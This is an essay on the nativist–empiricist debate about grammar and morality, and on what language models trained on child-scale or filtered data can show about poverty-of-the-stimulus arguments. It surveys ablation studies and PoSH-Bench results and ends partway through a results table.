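# Using Trained Models to Test Whether Human Values Are Innate or Learned

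## Innate or learned: the dispute about grammar and morality

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how much of human morality is innate and how much is learned. Much of the current debate is modeled on the same disagreement about grammar in linguistics. Both debates start from the fact that people quickly and confidently judge cases that nobody taught them to judge.

English speakers turn "The man who is tall is in the room" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front, which gives "Is the man who is tall in the room?" Few of them could state the rule they follow. A simpler rule, moving the first "is" to the front, works for short sentences such as "The man is tall", but here it would produce "Is the man who tall is in the room?" A child who had heard only short sentences would have no obvious reason to reject the simpler rule. Yet children do not make this mistake, according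 to the philosopher Gabe Dupre in *Innateness and Language*, an encyclopedia survey of the debate.

The standard moral example is a runaway trolley heading for five people. Most people think a bystander may pull a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. Most also think a bystander may not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it, although this too would kill one person and save five. One rule that fits both judgments is that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Parents do not usually teach this rule, and many people who follow it cannot put it into words.

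### What the two sides hold

Nativism is the view that a capacity depends on innate knowledge or biases specific to its domain, such as grammar or morality. Empiricism is the view that general-purpose learning from experience is enough to acquire it. Both sides accept that the mind has some innate structure. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, whom Dupre treats as a leading empiricist about language, credits children with innate systems for recognizing patterns, inferring what others are thinking, paying attention and cooperating, but denies that they have an innate system dedicated to language.

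The words "innate" and "nativist" are both easy to misread. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, uses "innate" to mean "unlearned", and points out that nobody could learn anything without some unlearned way of learning. An innate trait may appear after birth, and it may later change. People innately dislike bitter tastes, for example, but come to enjoy coffee. Some linguists call anyone who accepts innate abilities of any kind a "nativist", which makes nearly everyone a nativist. Under the definitions above, however, someone who thinks that children learn grammar with innate but all-purpose abilities is an empiricist.

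### Beliefs, learning biases and drives

The claim that morality is innate can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may leave the others untouched.

The claim that morality is innate can mean that people have innate moral beliefs, for instance that harming the innocent is wrong. The usual evidence is that such rules appear in every culture. In *Is Morality Innate?*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz doubts that they do, citing torture, endless feuding in the Amazon, and the Ilongot of Luzon, among whom a boy became a man by taking the head of an innocent person from the next village. Every culture does forbid some harm, but no society could hold together otherwise. Even a universal rule need not be innate. Most cultures have fire, weapons and marriage, probably because people with similar minds face similar problems.

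The ambitious version of moral nativism borrows an idea from Chomsky's linguistics. It holds that people are born with fixed moral principles and a few adjustable settings, or parameters, which the local culture switches one way or the other. This version can account for much of the variation that Prinz describes, because cultures could share a principle against killing and differ in the exceptions. A weaker version holds only that people have innate biases that make some kinds of moral rule easier for children to learn than others. Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, compared the two and found little evidence for principles and parameters, but they took how easily people learn certain rules as a sign that the brain is somehow prepared for them.

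Finally, the claim can concern emotions or drives, such as distress at another's pain, pleasure in company, or a liking for those who help. Prinz accepts that people may be biologically prone to care about one another but rejects moral nativism, because being sociable is not the same as judging that something is wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* similarly distinguishes infants' preference for helpful behavior from full moral judgment. A drive can also work as a learning bias, as with the innate emotional mechanisms Carruthers discusses, which let children absorb their culture's values quickly. Still, if a general-purpose learner extracted a moral rule from ordinary experience, that would count against the need for innate beliefs or specialized learning biases, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether humans have innate sympathy.

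### The poverty of the stimulus

The main argument for nativism, in grammar and in morality, is the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. It infers from "learners know more than their evidence supports" that "they bring innate, domain-specific knowledge". Dupre sets it out for language, and the same steps fit any domain:

1. Learners acquire a certain piece of knowledge, the target.
2. They meet a certain body of evidence.
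3. They have certain general-purpose learning mechanisms.
4. Those mechanisms, working on that evidence, could not arrive at the target.
5. So something innate, beyond general-purpose learning, helps learners to reach the target.
6. That innate contribution is specific to the domain.
7. So learners have innate, domain-specific knowledge or biases.

Premise 4 is a claim about ambiguity. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, the linguists Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) describe a learner who must choose from a set of candidate rules, H = {h₀, h₁, …, hₙ}, where h₀ is correct. The evidence rules out some of the incorrect rules but not all of them, yet learners reliably settle on h₀. In the example of the tall man, h₀ moves the sentence's main "is" and h₁ moves the first "is". Short sentences fit both rules.

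An empiricist can dispute almost any step of the argument. People may not know the target, theorists may have misdescribed it, the evidence may be richer than it looks, or general learning may be more powerful. The step to line 5 also has a gap, which Pearl discusses carefully in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*. Whatever guides the child must come before the evidence in question, but the child may have learned it earlier from other evidence. That earlier learning also needs explaining, and the explanation must eventually reach something innate, though possibly something quite general.

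So a great deal depends on premise 6. For grammar, there is at least a natural argument for it. The correct question rule refers to the main auxiliary verb of a sentence, and it is hard to see what use a child would have for that notion outside language. The trolley rule refers to intentions, means and side effects. People constantly use those notions to explain and predict what others do, even when no moral question arises, so the step from "innate" to "specific to morality" is harder to justify than the corresponding step in linguistics.

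Nativists have a reply to the claim that the evidence is richer than it looks. Dupre notes that even if the right evidence exists somewhere in a child's surroundings, the child must be able to notice it, process it and draw the right conclusion from it. An empiricist who explains how children learn one rule also needs a separate explanation for each further rule.

### Kinds of evidence

How poor the stimulus is depends on what counts as evidence. Positive evidence shows what a rule allows, and negative evidence shows what it excludes. Direct evidence shows the rule being learned, while indirect evidence only lets a learner infer it. The grammatical examples below come mostly from Pearl and concern the rule that English puts question words at the front of their clause. The moral examples are invented parallels and concern the rule that accidental damage deserves less blame than deliberate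 damage.

| Evidence | Grammar | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| Direct positive | The child hears "I saw what this penguin did." | A parent says that a brother who broke a cup by accident did nothing bad. |
| Direct negative | A parent says "You can't say 'I saw this penguin did what.'" | The child scolds the brother, and a parent says that this is unfair. |
| Indirect positive | The child hears other sentences in which a phrase moves to the front. | Adults ask "Did you mean to?" before they react. |
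| Indirect negative | A parent repeats the child's faulty sentence in its correct form. | A parent comforts the brother whom the child has just scolded. |

Parents seldom correct grammar explicitly, and Pearl reports that children tend to ignore the corrections they do get. Direct positive evidence can be scarce too. Yang and colleagues cite one count in which questions like the one about the tall man make up less than 0.1% of the sentences adults address to children; in their own collection of text, the figure was 0.22%. Much of the argument about grammar is therefore about what children can learn from indirect evidence.

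Ambiguous data may teach a learner more than intuition suggests. If a narrow rule allows three forms of sentence and a broad rule allows those three plus three more, all equally common, then each shared form is twice as probable under the narrow rule (1/3 against 1/6). After the learner hears ten sentences in the shared forms, the evidence favors the narrow rule by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand to one, even though no sentence contradicted the broad rule and nobody corrected the learner. Pearl describes this way of using ambiguous data as an ability that is not specific to language.

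Adults frequently tell children directly that an act is not allowed, with instructions such as "Don't hit" and "give it back." The premise that learners lack negative evidence therefore does not simply carry over from grammar to morality. The moral nativist has to argue that such instructions are too crude to teach the distinctions people end up drawing.

### How the comparison began

Chomsky argued in the 1960s that grammatical knowledge is largely unconscious and partly innate. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls suggested that describing people's sense of justice might resemble describing their sense of what is grammatical, since in both cases the true principles could be very different from the rules people cite. The philosopher Gilbert Harman took up the comparison in 1977. Susan Dwyer argued in 1999 that explicit instruction cannot account for the moral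 abilities children develop, and from 2000 on John Mikhail developed the most detailed version of the case, using trolley problems as his main data. In *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy* (2006), Hauser, Young and Cushman proposed a full research program around the hypothesis of a universal "moral faculty" that evaluates actions by their causes and consequences, much as a grammar evaluates strings of words. Ron Mallon, replying in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out*, thought the research well worth doing but saw no evidence for a specialized moral faculty.

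### Knowing and caring

Moral competence is the ability to tell moral distinctions apart, whether or not one is moved by them. Moral motivation is being moved to act by what one judges right or wrong. A swindler who knows exactly which of his deals are dishonest has plenty of the first and little of the second. (Linguists use "competence" a little differently, for the knowledge that underlies speech as opposed to what people actually say.)

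Researchers disagree about whether moral judgment in humans depends on emotion. Hauser and colleagues describe a strong version of their hypothesis in which judgment comes first and emotion follows. If that version is right, switching off the brain's emotional circuits would leave moral judgments normal but badly impair behavior. Prinz holds that moral judgments rest on emotions such as anger and guilt. He cites an experiment in which psychologists hypnotized people to feel disgust at a neutral word such as "often". Those people then judged characters in stories more harshly when the word appeared. He also cites evidence that psychopaths, who lack much of normal negative emotion, tend to treat moral rules as mere conventions.

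If Hauser and colleagues are right, a system without feelings might have full moral competence. On Prinz's account, such a system could sort every case as people do and still not have made a moral judgment. Its success would show at most that the distinctions can be found in the data. How to measure moral competence is also unsettled. *Language Model Moral Competence*, from the research lab MINT, describes a group of tests that define moral competence in different ways and so give different estimates of how much of it models have.

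### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token probability p, its error is −log p, which is small when p is close to 1. The training program then shifts all the adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Nobody enters rules of grammar or morality, so the network learns about them only because doing so helps it predict text.

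Post-training then shapes the model's behavior. Developers may train the model further on examples of good answers. They may also ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjust the language model until its answers score well. This is called learning from human feedback, although in some versions an AI model supplies the ratings. A chatbot's answer about the footbridge case may therefore reflect fairly explicit moral teaching. For that reason, researchers sometimes study "base" models, which have had only pretraining. For example, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, asked whether such models already have a capacity for moral reasoning that researchers can bring out without human supervision. But base models have also been trained on moral teaching, because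 ordinary pretraining text includes sermons, court rulings, advice columns and philosophy papers about trolley problems.

The training data also includes far more words than any child hears. Yang and colleagues estimate that a child hears very roughly 10 to 50 million words by age five. Dupre notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* that the largest models train on tens of trillions of tokens. That is hundreds of thousands of times as much. Researchers can instead train smaller models on child-scale data and choose what goes in.

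No one can build a learner without inductive biases, which make a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit its data equally well. Given the numbers 2, 4, 8, one learner expects 16 because each number doubles the last, and another expects 14 because the gaps grow by two. A network's inductive biases come from its design and from the way its internal numbers change during training. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, has components for linking words that are far apart in a text, which may already bias it toward the kind of structure that grammar has. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) argues that neither humans nor modern language models are general learners, and that the models have survived a selection process among many designs, somewhat as a species does.

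An empiricist can accept that learners have inductive biases without conceding nativism, because a general bias, such as a preference for simple patterns, would help with grammar, morality and chess alike. Nobody has knowingly built a moral rule, sympathy or guilt into a network before training, whereas no one can be confident that a newborn child lacks them. This makes networks tempting test subjects and raises the question of whether such a model can stand in for a human learner without innate morality.

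## What a trained model can and cannot prove about human learning

The direct way to find out whether children need a certain kind of evidence would be to raise some of them without it. The Holy Roman Emperor Frederick II reportedly did this in the thirteenth century by having infants raised without hearing any language, hoping to learn which language they knew from birth. Warstadt and Bowman (2022) retell the story in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* because neural networks allow a version of the experiment that harms nobody.

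Without such experiments, both sides have had to guess what a learner could learn from the evidence a child receives. In *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2022), Lan, Chemla and Katzir consider the difficulty of assessing what the evidence warrants a weakness of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) warns that intuitions may be unreliable about which parts of a language will help someone learn a particular construction, which is difficult to predict. Training a model lets researchers test what can be learned from the evidence, although the learner they test is not a child.

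### Taking the evidence away

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove a chosen kind of evidence from the training data, train a model on the rest, and test whether it still learns the rule. Warstadt and Bowman's toy example uses sentences with deeply nested clauses, such as "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives." To test whether learners must see sentences like this to tell that "lives" is right here and "live" is wrong, the experimenter deletes all sentences nested this deeply, trains the model, and checks whether it still gives "lives" the higher probability. If it does, that model did not need the deleted sentences.

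A model may learn a rule without innate values. To conclude that children do not need them either, researchers must show that the model had no substantive advantage over a child, such as more data, more helpful data, or a stronger built-in bias toward the rule. They must also show that the model learned what people know, rather than a shortcut that produces the same answers.

### Too much data, or the wrong kind

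GPT-3, a large model from 2020, was trained on about 200 billion words, which Warstadt and Bowman equate to 20,000 years of human experience. Suppose sentences that reveal a particular rule appear once in every ten million words. A child who has heard 50 million words would have heard about five of them, while GPT-3's training data would contain about 20,000. If GPT-3 has learned the rule, it may be because of those 20,000 sentences, so its success doesn't show whether five would have been enough.

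Limiting the number of words does not fully solve the problem. Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest to train models on at most 100 million words, usually train on the same text several times. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, object that a child hears the data only once. The organizers had defended the practice by arguing that people remember what they hear and can keep learning from the memory. They have since limited entrants to ten passes through the text. Children surely remember some of what they hear, but it is hard to believe that they replay all of it, word for word, ten times.

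The kind of data matters as well. Spaces and punctuation show a model where words and clauses end, and much written text has been edited. But text has no intonation, and a model that reads "the dog is barking" doesn't see the dog. Researchers have not agreed on what a realistic corpus would contain. Bazin and colleagues calculate that only about 19% of the training data for the winner of the second BabyLM contest was transcribed speech, and that about 10% was speech addressed to children.

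Even a small amount of text that explicitly discusses a moral rule could undermine a test of whether a model can learn that rule from indirect evidence. For example, if a few philosophy papers about trolley problems stay in the training data, the model may learn from them to distinguish killing as a means from killing as a side effect. An experimenter who finds that the model makes this distinction then cannot conclude that it learned to do so from indirect evidence.

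### Why success counts for more than failure

No existing model matches a child in every respect. Warstadt and Bowman list the main differences:

| | Advantages of humans | Advantages of models |
|---|---|---|
| In the environment | Sight, touch and movement; interaction with people and things; intonation | Far more text; edited writing; punctuation |
| Built in | More adjustable connections; general learning biases; perhaps biases specific to language | Numerical precision; larger working memory |

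Taking away a model's advantages over a child is much easier than giving it the child's advantages. An experimenter can easily cut the training text to 50 million words, but nobody knows how to give a network the experiences a child has while growing up. Researchers can therefore come fairly close to building a learner that is worse off than a child, but they cannot build one that is at least as well off in every way.

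If a learner that is worse off than a child acquires the rule, a child should be able to acquire it too. If that learner fails, the cause may be the missing evidence or any of its other disadvantages. In the nested-clause example, a child can see whether there is one girl or several, which may make singular and plural verbs easier to learn. A text-only model that failed might have done so mainly because it couldn't see the girl, rather than because of the deleted sentences. Bazin and colleagues apply the same caution to the contest results. Models trained on child-scale data still do worse than people on grammar tests, but they think this doesn't settle whether grammar can be learned without language-specific biases.

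The argument from success also has a weakness, because it assumes that extra input can only help. Dupre points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that more information can make a child's task harder by adding possible explanations to choose from. A child in a noisy kitchen may therefore have a harder task in some respects than a model reading clean sentences, even though the child has more information.

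A model's success also leaves open how children come to know the rule. Something can be both learnable and innate because, as Warstadt and Bowman note, an individual born with crucial knowledge has an advantage over one who must acquire it. Suppose a model learned from ordinary conversation that deliberate harm deserves more blame than accidental harm. A nativist could no longer argue that the distinction is unlearnable and therefore must be innate. But it could still be innate, and only evidence about children could settle whether it is.

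### Any amount of data, or a child's amount

Nativists have made two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that a learner without innate grammatical knowledge could not learn grammar from any amount of data. The other is that such a learner could not learn it from the data a child gets.

Chomsky argued for something close to the stronger claim in 1957. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, but presumably nobody had ever uttered either. He inferred that any statistical model would rule out both for the same reason. Futrell and Mahowald (2025) trace such claims up to 2015 in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*. That year, Everaert and colleagues still held that statistical methods could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask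 if fixed the cars?" unless someone built in the right formal structures.

A model can refute a claim of this kind however much text it was trained on. Large models now rarely make grammatical mistakes, and this does not depend on the particular words having appeared together in their training text. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes a 2018 experiment in which Gulordava and colleagues replaced the content words of sentences with random ones, so that the sentences were grammatical but meaningless. Their networks still predicted the right verb form nearly as often as before.

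None of this affects the claim about a child's data, which only models trained on child-scale data can test. That is why Yang and colleagues trained theirs on 10 to 50 million words for PoSH-Bench, their test of the rules that nativists cite most. Likewise for morality, a large chatbot that judges trolley cases as people do is evidence that the distinctions are somewhere in human writing, but hardly any evidence about what a five-year-old could have worked out.

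Some critics think that networks cannot refute even the stronger claim, because a network can approximate any pattern. Futrell and Mahowald, who reject this view, explain it by comparing networks to Ptolemy's epicycles, which could reproduce any planetary path and so did not explain why planets move as they do. The comparison is fair when a researcher picks a model because it matches the human data. Cotterell (2026) proves in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* that for practically any pattern of reading difficulty, some language model fits it. But in an ablation experiment, the researcher fixes the network and the data beforehand, then sees which rule the network learns. A network that could represent any rule has more wrong rules it could learn, so Warstadt and Bowman deny that greater flexibility is always an advantage.

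### Prior odds and evidence

Bayes' rule makes the dispute more exact. Take the correct rule h₀, a rival h₁, and the data D that a learner has met. Then

P(h₀ | D) / P(h₁ | D) = P(h₀) / P(h₁) × P(D | h₀) / P(D | h₁)

The left side is the posterior odds, which is how much more probable the learner should find h₀ than h₁ after seeing the data. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which express the learner's inductive bias. The last is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the data are if h₀ is true than if h₁ is.

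If both rules fit every sentence equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at their prior value, however many sentences the learner hears. If the learner instead hears three independent sentences, each five times as likely under h₀ as under h₁, the likelihood ratio is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. A learner who started with even odds now favors h₀ by 125 to 1. One who started by favoring h₁ by 1,000 to 1 still favors it, but only by 8 to 1, and two more such sentences would change the odds to about 3 to 1 in favor of h₀.

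A nativist about a given rule claims that the child's data leave the likelihood ratio close to 1, so the preference for h₀ must come from a domain-specific prior. An empiricist can answer that indirect evidence makes the ratio larger than it looks, or that the prior favors h₀ for a general reason such as simplicity. An ablation experiment deliberately lowers the likelihood ratio. If the model still ends up with h₀, we cannot tell from that result alone whether the remaining data were enough or the network was biased toward h₀ from the start.

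Researchers can test a network's bias by giving it data with a likelihood ratio of 1. Warstadt and Bowman describe a test in which a network learns to sort sentences into two groups. "The boy who hugged a cat is sneezing" belongs to one group and "A boy who is hugging the cat sneezed" to the other. The labels fit both a grammatical rule (whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form) and a superficial one (whether "the" comes before "a"). The network then has to classify "A boy who hugged the cat is sneezing", which the two rules put in different groups. Since the data favored neither rule, the network's answer depends on its bias.

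### Is a transformer a neutral learner?

Warstadt and Bowman measure a learner's innate advantage by asking how often it would arrive at the target across all the environments it might typically meet:

A(L, H\*) = Σ P(e), summed over every environment e for which L(e) is in H\*

Here L(e) is the rule that learner L adopts in environment e, and H\* is the set of rules close enough to the human one to count as correct. If there were ten equally likely environments and the learner adopted a rule in H\* in nine of them, its advantage would be 0.9. Some of the environments should favor other rules, because a learner that adopts a rule in H\* even in those has a strong bias toward H\*. Measuring the advantage would require retraining the network repeatedly, and nobody could do the same with children.

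The indirect evidence about grammar is mostly reassuring. In 2020, McCoy and colleagues gave ambiguous examples of English question formation to several kinds of network that had no earlier training on text. None settled on the rule that depends on sentence structure. Petty and Frank got a similar result with transformers in 2021. So if a transformer later learns that rule from ordinary text, the text is probably the main reason.

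Warstadt and Bowman report that Baroni (2021) considers neural networks' biases too strong for them to stand in for an unbiased learner. Baroni would rather treat each network as a theory that makes explicit predictions about which sentences people will accept. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* also questions whether a model's performance, humanlike or not, bears on the debate over innateness in any simple way, given how much selection went into the model's design.

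The argument does not require a learner without any biases, which would be impossible. A model can show that learning a language does not require a language-specific bias only if it lacks such a bias and its general biases are no stronger than a child's. Deciding which biases are specific to language is harder. A preference for hierarchical structure would help with grammar, but people also use hierarchies in music and in sorting things into categories. Defenders of using models often show that models learn human-like languages more easily than "impossible" languages, which people could not naturally learn. This creates some tension in their case, because the more human-like a model's preferences are before training, the less the model can prove about learning without them.

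The same difficulty would arise with a moral rule. Engineers chose the transformer because it predicts text well, and much text is about what people did and why. If the design makes intentions easy to track, this would help a model tell deliberate harm from accidents, though the bias would not be specifically moral.

### Same output, same knowledge?

Language models learn from what people say (performance), not directly from the knowledge of language behind it (competence). In *(What) Can Deep Learning Contribute to Theoretical Linguistics?*, Dupre (2021) argues that they are therefore unlikely to reveal much about competence, because performance and competence "can differ arbitrarily". How someone pronounces "cat" depends partly on the rules of English, but also on how formal the occasion is and whether the speaker is drunk or eating. Linguists also attribute to speakers some structure that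 is never pronounced. In "The team that the millionaire bought lost", standard theories hold that the underlying structure contains "the team" twice, with a silent copy after "bought". A network could learn to produce such sentences without representing the copy, and training would not correct this because omitting a silent copy causes no prediction error.

In 2021 Dupre aimed this objection at theories of what adults know, and he left room for using networks to study how people learn. He has since applied it to the poverty of the stimulus too. That argument concerns what people know about their language, so a model that produces the same sentences by other means does not refute it. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) adds a comparison with programming languages. Neural models handle software code well, and code certainly has a formal grammar, so their success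 with English cannot show that English has none. (This does nothing for nativism, since nobody is born knowing the grammar of Python.)

A model's output can mislead. GPT-2, an earlier and smaller relative of GPT-3, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, which is 64 times what it gives "The ancient crustaceans expired", because its words are more common. Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, sentences that differ in only one respect. For example, they compare the probability of "are" with that of "is" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Even then, a model may be able to use shortcuts. Futrell and Mahowald mention that a program that only counts short sequences of words does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a standard collection of such pairs.

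Some researchers therefore look inside the network. In a probing study, they train a second, usually simpler model to predict some property, such as whether the subject is plural, from the network's internal activity. Critics object that because the second model is also trained, it is hard to be sure whether the network already represented the property or the second model learned it. In an intervention study, researchers alter the activity that seems to represent "plural" and check whether the network now produces a different verb. If it does, the network was using that information rather than just containing it.

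Millière thinks that such interventions, together with careful control of the training data, make it premature to dismiss models on Dupre's grounds. Futrell and Mahowald add that linguists can infer people's competence only from performance too, mainly from their judgments about sentences. Warstadt and Bowman largely agree with Dupre that networks are better models of performance than of competence. But they maintain that a network can have its own competence, which researchers can test and compare with ours.

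Probing and intervention can establish which distinctions a network uses. Showing that it uses them as people do would also require knowing how people use them, which linguists still debate. Dupre's objection is therefore strong against the claim that a network has learned the same rule that speakers have in their heads, but much weaker against the claim that general-purpose learning can recover, from a given body of text, the distinctions that people draw.

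The gap between what people think and what they say may be even wider for morality. What people write about right and wrong also reflects tact, loyalty and the wish to look good, and psychologists have no agreed account of people's moral rules to compare with a network's. A model that condemns pushing the man off the footbridge may be responding to the fact that he is used as a means, or only to the word "push". A minimal pair that keeps the word and changes whether the man is used as a means can separate those two explanations, but it can't show whether people reach the same verdict in the same way.

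## Grammar experiments with controlled training data

Researchers have tried this method far more often on grammar than on morality. Networks trained on about as many words as a child hears learn some of the rules that nativists cite but fail to learn others, including the rule for forming questions that the debate began with.

### Which networks prefer structure?

The correct rule for turning a statement into a question is to move the main auxiliary (a helping verb such as "do" or "can") to the front, which depends on the sentence's structure. A simpler but incorrect rule, moving the first auxiliary, depends only on word order. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) looked for networks that favor the structural rule when the training data fit both. They wrote a miniature English of 75 words and trained networks to form questions from statements in which the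 first auxiliary was also the main one. The networks then had to turn "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into a question. The correct question begins with "Do", but a network that moved the first auxiliary would begin it with "Don't".

Eight ordinary network designs, which read a sentence word by word, learned the training task. Two of them began 78% and 64% of the new questions with the right word, and the other six did so for between 1% and 43%. Small details of the design made a large difference. Engineers often treat the best performer as interchangeable with the LSTM, an older kind of network that keeps a running memory of what it has read, but no LSTM scored above 5%.

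A second task tested whether the two successful designs had a general preference for structure. The networks had to put "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The answer is "swims" if the verb agrees with its subject and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun. No ordinary design got this right more than 4% of the time, so the two designs must have favored the main auxiliary for some other reason.

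Only one design did well on both tasks, scoring 99% and 94%. It processed each sentence as a tree, with phrases inside larger phrases, and the researchers gave it the correct tree for every sentence. When they gave it wrong trees, its scores fell to 5% and 7%. An ordinary network that received the correct trees as brackets in the text scored 35% and 0%. The failures did not come from an inability to represent the question rule, since an ordinary network and the tree network both chose the right first word every time after training on examples that clearly supported the rule.

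This gives nativists some support, though children don't receive correctly analyzed sentences as the tree network did. A child who learned the way the network did would need another source for the trees. McCoy and colleagues mention innate knowledge of likely trees as one possible source, but also an innate tendency to work the trees out from intonation or meaning.

### Training on speech to children

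A language of 75 words lacks most of the clues that real speech might contain. For *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues therefore used CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children. After removing the children's own speech, they had 9.6 million words, close to the low end of what American children hear by age three. They trained ten LSTMs and ten transformers on this text.

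The networks learned the general patterns of the text well and passed most of a set of easier grammar tests. For the question rule, they assigned probabilities to six versions of each question. For example, the correct question from "The dog who has seen a boy did try" is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" Another version, "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?", is wrong but still follows the structure of the sentence. The LSTMs gave the highest probability to one of these two versions in 26% of cases, and the transformers in 27%. Random choice would give 33%.

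In another experiment, the researchers trained networks directly on 10,870 pairs of statements and questions from the archive. The networks nearly always began ordinary questions with the right word. When the two rules gave different answers, the networks followed word order more often than structure. With some pairs of auxiliaries, they followed neither rule and usually began the question with the same auxiliary, wherever it stood in the statement. Few people on either side of the debate had considered that a learner might form rules about particular words.

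Children between three and five also make many mistakes with these questions, but most are like "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?", so the networks failed in a different way. Yedetore and colleagues concluded that learners probably need a bias toward hierarchical structure, because no other general-purpose networks model text as well as these do. They acknowledged that children might instead be helped by what they see, by intonation or by meaning. Other researchers have since had more success by training networks for much longer, adding sentences with complex syntax, or training on meaning as well as form, but according to Yang and colleagues, most of those results come from artificial data.

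### Rare phrases and missing words

Indirect evidence can be enough to learn some grammatical rules. In English, "a" normally goes with a singular noun, yet people say "a beautiful five days". *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) found that models trained on modest amounts of text could learn this construction even when the text contained no examples of it. The models relied on more common related constructions, such as "a few days". This ablation experiment succeeded, but nativists have not based their argument on phrases like this one.

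Linguists who argue that some knowledge of grammar is innate have based their case partly on sentences with "who" and "what". In "I know who you talked with yesterday", "who" is the object of "with", so there is a gap after "with" where the object would normally go. In English, a gap can't appear inside certain phrases, which linguists call islands. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is fine, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not, because the gap after "seeing" is inside an island. Children learn this even though adults rarely tell them which questions are ungrammatical.

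Wilcox, Futrell and Levy had argued that language models learn about islands from text alone. Lan and colleagues replied by testing an exception, in which a second gap makes a gap inside an island acceptable. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon" is grammatical, with gaps after "to" and "annoy". If "you" fills the gap after "annoy", the sentence becomes ungrammatical. Linguists call the gap after "to" parasitic because it depends on the other gap. A similar pattern occurs with "and", as in "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon."

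The researchers tested seven models on thousands of such sentences. The models' training data ranged from 8.6 million to 402 billion tokens. GPT-3 preferred the grammatical version in 41% of the parasitic-gap cases, and no other model did in more than 18%. On the sentences with "and", GPT-3 scored 72%, and no other model scored more than about 30%.

One possible excuse for the models is that "annoy you" is simply a much more common phrase than "annoy soon". A fairer test is whether "who" at least makes a gap *more* likely than it would otherwise be. The researchers measured this with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, which is high for unexpected words. They calculated

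Δ = surprisal of the word that fills the gap − surprisal of the word that leaves it open

once for a sentence with "who" and once for a matching sentence with "that". A model passes if Δ is higher with "who". One of the worst failures came from the LSTM trained on speech to children. After "I know who Bob's effort to call is going to bother", it gave "you" a surprisal of 0.64 and "eventually" 14.75, so Δ = −14.11. After "I know that Bob's effort to call Mary is going to bother", the figures were 1.70 and 12.74, so Δ = −11.04. In this case the word "who" made the model expect a gap even less. Only the two largest models did convincingly well on this lenient test.

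The fault could still lie with the networks and not with their data. To check, Lan and colleagues retrained a transformer on Wikipedia with 200 extra sentences that showed the two patterns:

| | Strict test, before | Strict test, after | Lenient test, before | Lenient test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps | 1.3% | 5.3% | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Sentences with "and" | 13.7% | 35.8% | 56.7% | 97.2% |

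The large gains on the lenient test suggest that the original text contained too little evidence, as nativists would expect. But even after training on the extra sentences, the model still preferred the wrong version of about 19 in 20 parasitic-gap sentences, so poor data may not be the whole explanation. The researchers also retrained only one model, and only once.

### PoSH-Bench

These studies are hard to compare because they used different rules, networks and data. In February 2026, Yang and colleagues released PoSH-Bench, which tests the same models on several rules that nativists often cite. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on 10, 30 and 50 million words, three times for each amount. About three quarters of the text was transcribed speech, including film subtitles and conversations with children. The rest came from simple stories, books and an encyclopedia in simplified English.

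The tests consist of 4,500 minimal pairs, covering four rules:

| Rule | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions: move the main auxiliary | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
| Islands: no gaps inside certain phrases | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding: "herself" refers to someone in its own clause | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
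| "Wanna": "want to" sometimes cannot contract | When do you wanna go? | Who do you wanna go? |

A model gets a pair right if the grammatical sentence has the lower perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower perplexity means the model predicts the sentence better. Random guessing would get 50% of pairs right.

For the ablation, the researchers used a program to delete sentences that might directly show the question rule or the binding rule. The program removed questions whose subject contained a relative clause, such as "who is in the corner". It also removed sentences in which a word like "herself" followed two or more nouns or pronouns. For each rule, the researchers then read 1,000 of the suspicious sentences that remained. They found no direct evidence for the question rule and six sentences relevant to binding,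 which suggests that about 30 such sentences remained in the whole collection. The rules for islands and "wanna" needed no filtering, because ordinary speech contains no direct positive evidence for them.

| | 10 million words, filtered | 50 million words, filtered | 100 million words, unfiltered | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes/no questions** | 54% | 54% | 51% | 38% up to about 4½, then 80% |
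| **Islands, average** | 72% | 73% | 80% | |
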